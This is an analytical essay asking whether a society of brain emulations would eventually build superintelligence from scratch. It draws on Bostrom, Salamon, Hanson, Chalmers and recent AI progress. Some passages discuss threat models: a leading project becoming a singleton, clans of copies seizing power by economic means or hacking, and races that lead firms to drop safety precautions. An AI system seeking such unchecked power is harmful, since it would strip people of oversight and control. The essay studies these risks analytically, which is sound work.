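# Would a Civilization of Brain Emulations Ever Build Superintelligence from Scratch?

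## Emulations, AI built from scratch, and the problem of two transitions

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a human mind into a computer. Technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to capture its cells and the connections between them, turn the scan into a model, and run the model on a computer. If the copy were good enough, it would remember what the original person remembered and think and behave as that person does. Nobody has come close to doing this with a human brain.

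Brain emulation offers another route to machines that think at a human level, one that starts with minds people already know something about. Some writers have therefore hoped that emulations would arrive before engineers build superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The standing objection is that emulations could do AI research too. An emulation civilization, a society in which emulations do most of the work, research and governing, might eventually build superintelligence itself. Humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions, and the first would only have delayed the second. This objection might not hold if emulations stayed competitive with engineered software, enhanced themselves into superintelligence, were outcompeted by a brain-like AI that isn't a copy of any person, or lived under a government that forbids building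 superintelligence from scratch.

### What each kind of mind takes from a brain

An emulation copies as much as possible from one particular brain. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes a copy "so exact that it has your behaviors, your goals, your voice". It is hard to decide what counts as exact. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If a reader asks about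 a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

De novo AI, or AI built from scratch, is made without copying a brain. Today's large language models are an example. They learn much of what people know from text that people wrote, but nobody scans a brain to build them.

Neuromorphic AI lies between emulations and AI built from scratch. Its designers borrow structure or learned content from brains without copying any person. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), by the startup Eon Systems, describes a small-scale example from fly research. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with 64 types of cell, connected according to the wiring of the fly's motion-vision pathway. They trained it on a visual task to set much of what the wiring didn't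 determine, and it then predicted the activity of real neurons in that pathway. The network models only one part of a fly and is far from general intelligence, but a network built the same way from human cortex and trained on a broader task would be neuromorphic AI in the full sense.

Because emulations and de novo AI are both software, they can be copied and sped up in ways that biological people can't. Training a human engineer takes decades, while copying an emulated engineer would take as long as copying a file, and the copy would need only a computer to run on. Salamon adds that an emulation could save itself when it was most productive and restart from that point whenever its mood or energy sagged. Biology limits how fast neurons fire, but a model of neurons runs as fast as its hardware can update it. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would experience 1,000 years of subjective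 time in one calendar year. Copies help with work that a team can divide up, while speed also helps with work that one mind has to do in sequence.

### Bostrom's two transitions

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) discusses whether anyone should promote emulation research. He begins with the first transition, from a human world to one that runs on emulations. He considers three reasons to think this transition would be safer than a direct jump to AI, and has reservations about each.

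People understand the strengths and weaknesses of human intellects, so an unmodified emulation ought to hold fewer surprises than alien software. But that familiarity would not show how the emulation would respond to enhancement, and a careful programmer could perhaps design an AI whose behaviour under modification is easier to predict. Emulations would also inherit human motives, provided the copy is faithful enough. But Bostrom notes that humans "can be untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel", and that nobody can easily predict what even a virtuous person would do after a large boost in intelligence and a chance at world domination. The remaining argument for emulations is that they might lead to a slower takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Emulations use computing power less efficiently than AI could, so there might be less spare hardware for them to spread into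 when they arrive, and they might outdo people only in speed and numbers. Bostrom finds it unclear whether takeoff would be slower. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on his book, even suggests that emulation might bring the more abrupt takeoff. This seems plausible because a brain model missing one essential ingredient may be nearly useless until someone supplies it.

Even if the transition to emulations goes well, AI remains possible, and Bostrom thinks it is ultimately the stronger technology. Mature AI would make emulations obsolete for every purpose except preserving individual human minds, but emulations would not make AI obsolete. A world that develops AI first may therefore face only one transition, while a world that develops emulations first may face two. The total risk in the second case is the risk of the first transition plus the risk of the second, given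 that the world survived the first.

He does think the second transition would be easier in a world of emulations. They would be fast, and possibly far more numerous than biological humans, so the ability gap between the AI and those trying to control it would be narrower and the transition less explosive. He gives this argument only modest weight, since the gap could still be wide. The argument would be stronger if the emulations were somewhat smarter than ordinary humans, or if their makers had chosen to emulate people from the top of the human range.

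The other argument is that fast emulations could have a long time to work out how to build safe AI. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival in emulation technology, and its first emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned with safety. At 100,000 times human speed, they would have 50,000 subjective years before any competing emulation exists. If the front-runner used its lead to become a singleton, a single power able to prevent any rival from arising, there would be no time limit. Salamon makes the same calculation using a historical lead. By her count, the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb, which would be 4,000 subjective years at a thousandfold speed-up.

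These figures overstate the benefit of speed, because an emulation that thinks faster finds its computers slower. Salamon counts this as an advantage. She cites a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, because better computers reduce the skill required. For emulations that sped up along with the hardware, the minimum would stop falling, and they could closely monitor the AI programs they were testing. But slower computers also make Bostrom's 50,000 years less useful. At 100,000 times human speed, a program that runs for one hour takes more than eleven subjective years to finish. The project's machines perform no more computation in those six months than they would have for human researchers, and they now have to run the researchers as well. The extra time helps a great deal with proofs and arguments, but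 much less with anything that requires training a large system and observing it. Nobody knows how the problem of safe AI divides between the two, so 50,000 years is best read as an upper limit.

Bostrom thinks the AI transition would probably be less risky if emulation came first, but once he adds the risk of the emulation transition, he calls the comparison with AI-first "very unclear". He thinks the emulation path is attractive only to someone who is quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to handle AI and who worries little about neuromorphic AI, a world with many competing powers, and the second transition. The two technologies would also need to be close in time, since otherwise a push for emulation would change nothing.

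### Whether an emulation civilization could last

Bostrom treats the second transition as a complication, while Salamon and Shulman treat it as close to inevitable because, in their view, emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities, then emulated researchers can design it faster. So a world that starts with emulation ends either at AGI or, in Salamon's words, "at somehow the stable cessation of research".

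Other pressures push in the same direction. A brain is badly organised for self-improvement (she compares it to spaghetti code), but evolution improved brains by trying variations. Emulations could do the same by altering brains and educations, then copying whatever worked across all available hardware. A clan of copies of one person might take over by economic means or by hacking and use its position to invent powerful AI. Prolonged competition could also erode the values that made emulations seem safe.

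Salamon still thinks that developing emulations first would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, mainly because a lead in emulation would let the leader design safety measures before a rival catches up. She argues that the present world is also unstable and will eventually end in extinction, totalitarianism, or an explosion of machine intelligence that people control or fail to control. She is least sure that anyone could make emulation come first.

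The argument from faster researchers persuasively shows that emulations would be able to build AGI, but not that they would build it. She also doesn't explain in the talk how research might stop for good.

### What a second transition needs

An emulation civilization will produce a superintelligence from scratch only if emulations can build it, someone has a reason to do so, and nobody stops them.

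Ability is the hardest of these conditions to argue away. If emulated researchers with centuries of subjective time could not build superintelligence from scratch, biological researchers presumably could not either, and there would be no reason to dispute which technology should come first. The remaining questions are who would build it, why, and who might stop them.

If emulations stay competitive with engineered software, firms and states would gain little by designing a new kind of worker. Other reasons to build one would remain, such as curiosity, ideology or the hope of a military edge, and a single group with such a motive might be enough to do it.

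Emulations that had already made themselves superintelligent would have less need for a separate AI, and they might be strong enough to prevent anyone else from building one. But they would also be more able than ever to build one themselves, and safety would depend entirely on what they had come to want.

If research meant for emulation produces a neuromorphic AI before anyone completes an emulation, there will be no emulation civilization to build superintelligence. The objection about two transitions would then technically fail, because there would be only one transition, to AI, and it might come early.

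A ban on building superintelligence from scratch would leave emulations with both the ability and the reasons to build it, so it would have to prevent them from doing so for as long as they had both. If they ran at a thousand times human speed, they would experience a calendar decade as 10,000 years.

### How far brain emulation has got

The most thorough survey of the field is by Zanichelli and colleagues. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and they sort the work into mapping a brain's structure, recording its activity and running a model of it. Their findings for the five species they cover are roughly as follows.

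| Species (number of neurons) | Mapped | Recorded | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* (300) | About ten complete wiring maps | About half the neurons at once | 136 neurons in a virtual body that reproduces zigzag crawling |
| Zebrafish larva (about 100,000) | Several whole-brain scans; tracing and checking still under way | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits |
| Fruit fly (about 140,000) | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons at once | Whole-brain model of responses in feeding and grooming |
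| Mouse (about 70 million) | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million cortical neurons, about 1% | Patches of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human (about 86 billion) | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny volumes, in patients | Runs near human scale with simplified neurons, as feasibility tests |

Mapping has moved fastest. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at that price, a mouse brain would cost around $7 billion, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. In September 2026, Google Research announced the publication of the complete male fly map in *A connectomics milestone* and called it the largest brain map to date, so finished maps have only reached the size of an insect brain.

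According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain simultaneously at single-cell resolution. The methods with the widest coverage usually take between one and thirty readings a second, too few to catch individual signals in many kinds of neuron. These limits matter because a wiring map is not enough to predict how a brain behaves. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on the others, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy would predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has fully emulated the worm, and nobody knows which biological details such an emulation would need.

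According to Carboncopies, a brain-emulation foundation, Eon Systems posted a video in March 2026 of a virtual fruit fly that walks, grooms itself, finds food and eats, and its chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly. The AI news site The Decoder reported the claim, along with a plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*.

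The company's technical account, which followed within days, is much more modest. The brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each neuron adds up incoming signals, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how little of the model was measured. The map shows which cells connect and at how many points. Software guessed from images which chemical each synapse uses, and every neuron has the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure those cell by cell. Researchers tested the model's predictions by using light to switch on particular neurons in living flies, and only some held.

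The link between brain and body is looser still. Eon Systems says the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and the model uses a handful of them to control turning, speed, grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron affects a given movement. The company calls the visual signals somewhat "decorative" because they hardly influence what the simulated fly does, and it says learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critic asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The ready-made controllers do much of the nerve cord's job.

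The fly ingeniously combines existing parts, but it falls well short of the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation, which includes neurons with internal structure and connections that grow and change. Shiu worked on the Eon fly and also co-wrote that survey, so the survey is not the work of a rival group. Emulating a mouse within two years would require a wiring map about 500 times larger than the piece of mouse cortex reconstructed so far.

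In December 2026, *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported a different sort of mouse copy. The San Francisco startup Exin had connected Claude Opus 5, a large language model from Anthropic, to a living mouse for three nights. The AI received the animal's brain waves, muscle signals and movements, chose which images and sounds to present within safety limits, predicted the response, compared the prediction with what the mouse did, and revised its model. It ran 2,185 such trials on the third night. The company's chief executive concedes that predicting single responses and handling new kinds of stimulus remain hard. The data come from one mouse, and no peer-reviewed paper supports the result. Even if the result holds up, the model, as in the diary case, predicts an animal's outputs without reproducing the causes inside it.

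The experiment shows more about the state of de novo AI than about emulation. A system that engineers built without scanning anyone's brain can already plan and run neuroscience experiments through the night, while emulation researchers have yet to finish emulating a worm with 300 neurons. On present evidence, AI built from scratch will reach human level long before anyone copies a human mind. The question of what an emulation civilization would do becomes relevant if governments or companies hold AI back for a long time while neuroscience continues. Salamon mentions another possibility, in which people might use a limited and only partly controlled AI to produce emulations, and the emulations would then work on the AI's more capable successors.

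## Whether engineered software would outcompete emulations

If emulations arrive before AI built from scratch reaches human level, Salamon's argument from faster researchers implies that, by default, the emulations would before long design a better AI. That AI would take over their work, beginning the second transition.

### The ceiling on a copied brain

Engineers could try to improve emulations too, so AI would not obviously end up better. Daniel Eth (2017) argues in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that the architecture of the human brain constrains emulations, while people who design AI from scratch can choose any architecture. Small changes might lift either kind of mind above every biological human, but Eth presumes that AI has a higher upper limit and a steeper path of improvement. He therefore thinks a later shift from emulations to AI is likely,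 and probably much riskier than the arrival of emulations.

The argument is plausible, but Eth doesn't estimate where the ceiling is. If the human architecture could support a mind far more capable than any living person, emulations might compete for a long time before they reached its limits. Employers also choose whatever does the job most cheaply now, not the technology that might eventually become most capable, so they could still choose a mind with a lower ceiling for many kinds of work.

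### Hanson's case for brain code

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued that emulations would win on that test in a large part of the economy. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he forecasts a society run by emulations, or "ems", and assumes that they have not been modified much.

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson begins with how old technologies die out. Air-conditioning has replaced fans and thick walls in most buildings in hot, rich places, but people still walk, wear wool and read paper books, although newer alternatives have existed for a long time. He argues that a new technology wipes out an old one when its average advantage is large compared with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. Mental work covers an enormous range of tasks, and both people and computer systems vary widely, so he would normally expect computers to displace human minds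 gradually, much as machines have taken over manual work.

Computer chips improve quickly while human brains hardly improve, which gives computers a growing advantage at every mental task. That could push people out of nearly all mental work in a short time. Emulation would remove this advantage, because the software of a human brain would run on the same chips as other software. Hanson expects emulations to become much cheaper than human workers soon after they appear, and to take back many of the jobs that people had recently lost to computers. After that, competition between emulations and other software would depend on which is better at each task.

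Many people think human-like software would lose this contest too. Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* lists their reasons: other software could be free of human biases, scale better, remember more reliably, and be easier to understand and modify. In August 2017 he ran two informal polls of his Twitter followers on the question. When he told them to assume that all future software would resemble either brains or the software people write now, only about a quarter expected the brain-like kind to lose badly. Most of those who expected human-like software to fade away expected an entirely new category to replace it. Hanson found this odd, because the usual complaints about human-like software are reasons to prefer familiar software, and few respondents seemed to expect familiar software to win. A new category would also start at a disadvantage because nobody would have spent decades fitting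 it to existing systems, while human minds already fit language, firms, law and government.

His positive case for brains is in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, which compares how programmers and evolution produce code. A programmer who needs a new function usually writes it from scratch. To keep the program manageable, the programmer divides it into modules that depend on each other as little as possible. Programmers rarely spend much effort on finding the best overall organisation, because the program won't last long enough to make that effort worthwhile. Software "rots", meaning that each adaptation to new circumstances makes it more fragile and harder to change. After ten years of changes in tax law, a payroll program may have so many special cases that writing a new one is cheaper.

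Unlike a programmer, evolution could not start with a blank file. Brain tissue takes up space and burns energy, and in a brain the hardware and the software are the same thing. A new ability therefore needed more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or a more compact way of doing both. Over a very long time, selection favoured brains that used the same general machinery for many purposes. Hanson calls the result abstract (one general system replaces many similar ones) and integrated (the parts are densely connected). He thinks this explains why brains are versatile and tolerate local damage, and why the evolved systems people learn with show little sign of rot, even though individuals become less flexible with age.

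He also proposed a test of the idea that less integrated writers produce less integrated code. If it is true, code written by other software should be even more modular than human-written code and should rot faster. One commenter agreed, pointing out that when a program generates code from a database's layout, programmers regenerate the code every time the layout changes. But regenerating it takes almost no effort, so programmers would do it however slowly the code rotted, and the example is only weak evidence about brains.

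Hanson concludes from this comparison that engineered software should get tasks that are small, self-contained or quick to change, and tasks that need fast and precise communication across distances larger than a brain. Emulations should keep tasks that are broad, stable and closely connected to many other tasks. In a shipping company, for instance, software might assign containers to ships while emulations negotiated with ports and decided which routes to open. Hanson expects emulations to cluster near the top of organisations. He also expects some inertia in which kind of worker does a job, because workers coordinate more easily with their own kind.

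Engineered software could still improve and take over more of these tasks, but Hanson expects this to happen gradually. The exception would be if a single team found one or a few key insights and quickly built a system better than every human and machine at nearly all mental tasks. He calls this "pretty crazy", though not impossible, because it would need an innovation far lumpier than any in the recent history of computing. In *The Age of Em* he expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 5% of possible futures. In the later blog post he raised the figure to 80% and offered to bet on it at even odds. The terms he proposed are rather loose. He would bet that, within some number of economic doublings after emulations become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when they earn more than some share of world income and his book describes their world well. He left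 both numbers open, and he thinks the book would remain fairly relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of world income.

### How long the emulation era would last

Even on Hanson's account, the era of emulations might be short in calendar time. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (July 2016), he said that a typical emulation would run at 1,000 times human speed and that the era "may only last a year or two". He said something else might follow, but he did not know what.

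At 1,000 times human speed, one or two calendar years would be 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years. Hanson estimates that an emulation has a useful career of perhaps a subjective century before it has to retire to a slower speed. Such a career would take about 37 calendar days, so the whole era would have room for ten to twenty careers in succession.

Whether the change is "gradual" therefore depends on the unit of time. Hanson says he measures the long future he predicts for brain code in doublings of the economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to one of his later posts, quotes his expectation that the world economy may one day double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. If a doubling took three months, an emulation era of one or two years would contain four to eight of them. The economy would grow 16-fold to 256-fold, which would take 60 to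 120 years at today's pace. By this measure, emulations might lose their jobs slowly even though biological people saw the whole process take only a year or two.

Hanson thinks that because AI improves gradually, people concerned about it can reasonably wait for clearer signs of trouble. Emulations would have centuries to notice such signs, but biological people, and any law or treaty that moved at their speed, would have months.

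Research that depends on training large systems would still be limited by the speed of the computers. If each training run took three calendar months, only four to eight could be done one after another during the era. But later runs could be much larger than earlier ones, because the economy supplying the hardware would have grown so much.

### What trained AI changes

Hanson was mostly comparing brains with software that people write by hand. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?* he mentions that "a few parts" of artificial code come from statistical analysis of large datasets. Large language models get most of their abilities that way. Their developers write a fairly small program that defines a network and a training procedure, and training then sets the billions of numbers that let the network translate a contract or find an error in a proof.

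This weakens the central part of Hanson's argument. A trained network is densely connected like a brain, not divided into tidy modules. It has far too few parameters to memorise all its training data, so it does better when it learns general patterns. Hanson attributes brains' good organisation to a similar shortage of space. Trained networks also get some of the human advantage in dealing with existing institutions, because they learn from what people have written about law, firms and government. They look rather like the new category of software that his Twitter followers expected.

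The part of his case about rot is harder to judge. AI companies replace their models every few months, which might mean that trained networks age badly, or only that better ones keep becoming possible. Post-training provides some evidence that people can adapt old networks. In post-training, developers take a network that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further to make it more useful. PostTrainBench tests how well AI systems can do this to another model without human help. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026. By August 2026, Locus, a system the company Intology built around Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7%. Opus 5 scored 34.1% without Intology's additions. With more computing power, Locus also produced models that did better across the tests than the version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model,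 that its human developers had tuned and released. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, but Intology says the benchmark's creators verified the results.

These scores bear on the default expectation as well as on rot. Hanson's division of labour would leave the job of improving AI models largely to minds like ours, but engineered software is already doing some of it.

Progress in programming has outrun other people's forecasts too. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). A researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that forecasts for software engineering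 made on January 14 already seemed much too conservative a month later.

But none of this means that AI has replaced programmers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) collects estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of four times. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo weighed these and other sources and estimated two times. If he is right, AI roughly doubles a programmer's speed but still leaves them a great deal to do, which fits Hanson's picture of partial and uneven displacement.

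Hanson also seems to have been right that progress would not come from one team with one insight. PostTrainBench scores rose with a series of new models, then rose again when another company built on one of them. If he was wrong, it was about the pace, because many modest improvements can add up to a very general system in a few years.

By 2025, critics in online debates about emulation were directly challenging Hanson's explanation of why emulations wouldn't immediately invent human-level AI. By their account, he assumed AI progress slow enough that engineered software would overtake emulations only about five years into the emulation economy. The critics concede that this rate was plausible when he wrote, but argue that progress has since been close to exponential and that his explanation no longer works. Eth had noted in 2017 that Hanson's scenario depends on slow AI progress. Emulations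 must arrive long before human-level AI otherwise would, become cheaper than human workers, and settle into a stable economy, all before anyone builds another kind of human-level AI, even with emulations working on it.

I think the criticism succeeds against Hanson's timetable. It is weaker against his claim about what each kind of software does well, since an exponential trend in AI ability doesn't by itself show that AI will match people at broad, complicated jobs. It also doesn't settle what would happen in a world that had deliberately slowed AI, where the recent trend would not have continued. But emulations in that world would still know that large trained networks work, so any that wanted to build AI would start with a method that nobody had when Hanson published his book.

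The notes to Hanson's interview on the podcast Cognitive Revolution list a discussion of reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. They also list two of his reasons for patience: success at chess and routine benchmarks doesn't predict how AI will perform in the economy, and automation has grown steadily even while computing power grew exponentially. This reply to the criticism has some strength, because benchmark scores have often risen faster than the usefulness of the systems that earned them. But Hanson's own use of these systems weakens it. Zvi, in *AI #170*, quotes him in 2026 describing language models as something that sits next to him all the time and does what he tells it. More recently, the twelve posts on his blog between September 18 and October 26, 2026 are mainly about culture and morality. One is titled *Don't Other AIs*, but none has a title about emulations.

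Trained AI also removes much of the advantage emulations would have had as workers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to improve much faster within the next year or two as it begins to automate AI research. He thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. If he is right, emulations' speed and cheap copying wouldn't set them apart, and they would have to compete on judgement and breadth alone.

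### Why keeping jobs would not prevent superintelligence

Even if Hanson is right that emulations would keep most of the broad and tangled jobs, someone could still build a superintelligence. Emulations could earn 90% of all wages while one laboratory built a system far more capable than any of them.

The division of labour he predicts would even help such a laboratory. AI research draws on many fields, so it is the kind of job he expects emulations to keep. The better they are at it, the more capable they would be of designing their successor, and they would have 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years to do it.

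Hanson's claim about cost is the part of his case that bears on superintelligence. He argues that for a long time it would take unrealistically large investments to make artificial software as good as brains at the things brains do best. If so, superintelligence might stay out of reach for the whole emulation era. But "a long time" is again a number of economic doublings, and an investment that is unrealistic at the start of the era might be affordable after the economy has grown 16-fold, let alone 256-fold. Hanson grants that fully artificial code may eventually become as well integrated as brain code, though he adds that the descendants of brain code may have improved by then too. He also doesn't forecast lasting stability, since he told MIT IDE that something unknown would follow the emulation era. The post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* suggests that another leap in growth could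 come within a year or two of the shift to an AI-dominated economy.

Firms in an emulation economy would be tempted to build AI more to gain an edge over rivals than to cut labor costs. In Hanson's scenario, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an emulation. This might reduce the motive to build anything better, because a firm that replaced its emulated staff would save only on computing. That saving could still be worthwhile, since an emulation uses a whole simulated brain even for a simple chain of steps. But if every firm can hire copies of the same few hundred excellent workers, hiring them gives no firm an edge, and a firm with an AI that its rivals lack would gain a very large one. Eth points out that Hanson's world is much more competitive than ours, which could intensify the race to build AI and lead firms to treat safety precautions as too expensive.

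Some supporters of emulation argue that economic success could prevent superintelligence more directly. They say a society with many brilliant emulated scientists would lose less by doing without superintelligence. Emulations might also earn enough to buy most of the world's advanced chips, leaving anyone who built a dangerous AI with too little hardware to compete with them.

This plan could work only if the emulations did more than stay employed. Their owners would have to act together, although they compete hard in Hanson's scenario. The owners would also have to keep buying chips, because chip production would grow along with an economy that doubled every few months. An AI that earned more per chip than an emulation could outbid them for new hardware. The plan also assumes that a dangerous AI would need a large share of the world's chips, but nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence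 designed by emulations would need.

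## Emulations that enhance themselves into superintelligence

Emulations might produce a superintelligence by altering their own minds until they far outperformed every human, rather than by building a separate machine. The second transition would then happen inside minds that began as people. That might be safer than the arrival of an alien AI, or it might be much the same event. The answer depends partly on how far anyone can improve a copied brain before replacing most of it.

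In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a reason to expect that emulations would have difficulty enhancing themselves into superintelligence. He calls a way of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Emulation doesn't obviously qualify. Better scans and better models of neurons bring a copy closer to the original brain, but a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the person it copies, so exceeding that person's intelligence takes another method. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, and he reserves "superintelligence" for a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

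### Speed, copies and fresh starts

The mildest enhancement runs the mind faster without changing it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* gives the example of an emulation that lives a subjective century in one calendar week, which is about 5,200 times human speed. Speed helps with anything a person could do given enough time, such as reading everything written in a field, but it wouldn't help with a problem the person could never solve.

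Early emulations might think more slowly than humans. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints a 2008 blog debate in which a guest contributor, James Miller, guessed that the first emulation might need ten seconds for each second of human thought. He reasoned that some group would run one as soon as it could afford to. With $300 million, it could rent perhaps $3 billion worth of off-peak computers for a thousand hours. Faster emulations would have to wait for cheaper hardware.

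Copying doesn't change the mind either, but it multiplies the work the mind can do. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) classes an emulation as a possible "seed AI", a system that can start a cycle of self-improvement, partly because it could move onto more and faster hardware. Copying also makes education cheap. Shulman pointed out in the 2008 debate that nobody would teach a new programming language to every copy of an emulated programmer. An investor would pay for one copy to study, probably at very high speed, and then copy the graduate.

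Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* adds that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Their members' similarity is a weakness. If a thousand copies of one engineer review a design, they will probably all miss any flaw that the original would have missed.

Restarting from a saved state, which Salamon mentioned, would keep an emulation at its best. Slate Star Codex describes a surgeon who sleeps for one night and is then saved as a file, so that a rested copy can replace each one that gets tired. The review quotes Hanson's figures that mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute and recovers by about 1% a minute during rest, so people need roughly a tenth of the working day for breaks. A copy that skipped breaks and sleep could work around the clock, three times as long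 as a person with an eight-hour day. But it would never be better than the surgeon on a good morning, and each reset would erase whatever it had learned since the save. That hardly matters in routine surgery, but a researcher would forget every day's results and have to work from notes.

### Editing a simulated brain

In an emulation, every setting of the brain is a number in a file. Chalmers lists drugs, surgery, education and implants among the ways to enhance a biological brain, and an emulation could use simulated versions of all of them. Shulman imagines "digital nootropics", software equivalents of drugs that sharpen thinking. A real drug spreads through the whole brain and wears off at its own pace, but a simulated one could strengthen the effect of dopamine in a single region for exactly an hour. An unaltered copy could do the same work for comparison, and if something went wrong,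 a technician could restore the saved state.

Optimists about brain editing point out that electrical stimulation already improves performance on some narrow tasks. This suggests that small adjustments can help, but not that they can turn an ordinary person into a genius. If raising the level of one chemical made people much cleverer without drawbacks, evolution would probably have raised it already. Emulations might avoid some of the drawbacks, such as the energy that biological brains use, so a few easy gains may remain. However, engineers could not adjust a chemical that they had left out of the model to save computing power.

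Connection strengths are harder to tune. A brain has trillions of them, they hold the person's memories and skills, and nobody knows which ones to change. Salamon warns that brains can become "inhuman fast" once anyone starts editing them.

### Evolutionary search over copies

Trial and error would avoid the need to know in advance which changes help. Salamon suggests the idea briefly, and participants in online discussions of emulation have worked it out in more detail. A technician makes many copies of one emulation, changes each slightly, perhaps by altering how many branches certain neurons have or how easily connections strengthen, and tests them on difficult tasks. The technician then copies the best performers, changes the new copies slightly, and repeats the process.

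Because all the copies come from one scan, software could combine two helpful changes in the same brain, although changes that help separately may interfere with each other. After enough rounds of changes, the improved copies could take over the search for improvements and run it better than the original team did. The process might then become an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next.

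Testing limits how fast emulations could enhance themselves. No quick measurement shows how good a mind is at hard problems, so each modified copy needs time to try some. If 1,000 copies each got one subjective year at 1,000 times human speed, a round of testing would take about nine hours and a hundred rounds about 37 days. This would require enough hardware to run a million emulations at human speed. If a change affected how a brain develops, the copies would have to grow up before anyone could test them. At twenty subjective years each, a round would take about a week and a hundred rounds about two years.

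Biological people would find even the longer search alarmingly quick, but emulations running at the same speed as the copies would experience the shorter one as lasting a century.

Hanson doubts that such a search would get far, because brains are fragile and nobody understands them well enough to choose changes that are better than random. His critics reply that brains tolerate a great deal of damage. Some people function well after surgeons remove an entire hemisphere. This tolerance would help a search, which needs altered copies that still work, but it doesn't show that improvements are common. If harmful changes have little effect on a brain, helpful ones may have little effect too.

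The search would also harm many people. If nine in ten changes did damage, a hundred rounds of 1,000 copies would produce 90,000 damaged people, each with memories of a healthy life. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over a milder version. Hanson had described companies that would cut corners in an emulation to make it cheaper, checking each time that it stayed sane. Yudkowsky replied that an economist should at least mention when a corporate plan involves torture and murder. Hanson didn't find it obviously unethical to experiment on a willing volunteer, or on oneself.

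His answer relies on consent given before the change, but a damaged copy might no longer agree, even though it would remember agreeing. The people most willing to run such a search on their own copies would probably also be less troubled than most by the casualties, and the improved minds would descend from them.

A search improves only the abilities it tests. Chalmers argues more generally that an intelligence explosion matters only if the self-improving ability also improves other abilities that people care about. He thinks a measure of intelligence might track the capacity to calculate more closely than the capacity for wisdom. A search that rewarded programming could therefore produce brilliant programmers who are able to design AI but have poor judgement about whether they should.

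### Larger brains and built-in software

Engineers could also add simulated neurons. The skull limits the size of a biological brain, but an emulation would need only more computing power to grow. If extra cortex gave an emulated person a larger working memory, they could perhaps hold an entire proof or program in mind at once. But brain regions develop much of their function through growth and experience, and nobody knows whether an adult mind could make use of a new one. The rest of the brain would have to learn to communicate with it, and the new tissue might disrupt existing circuits.

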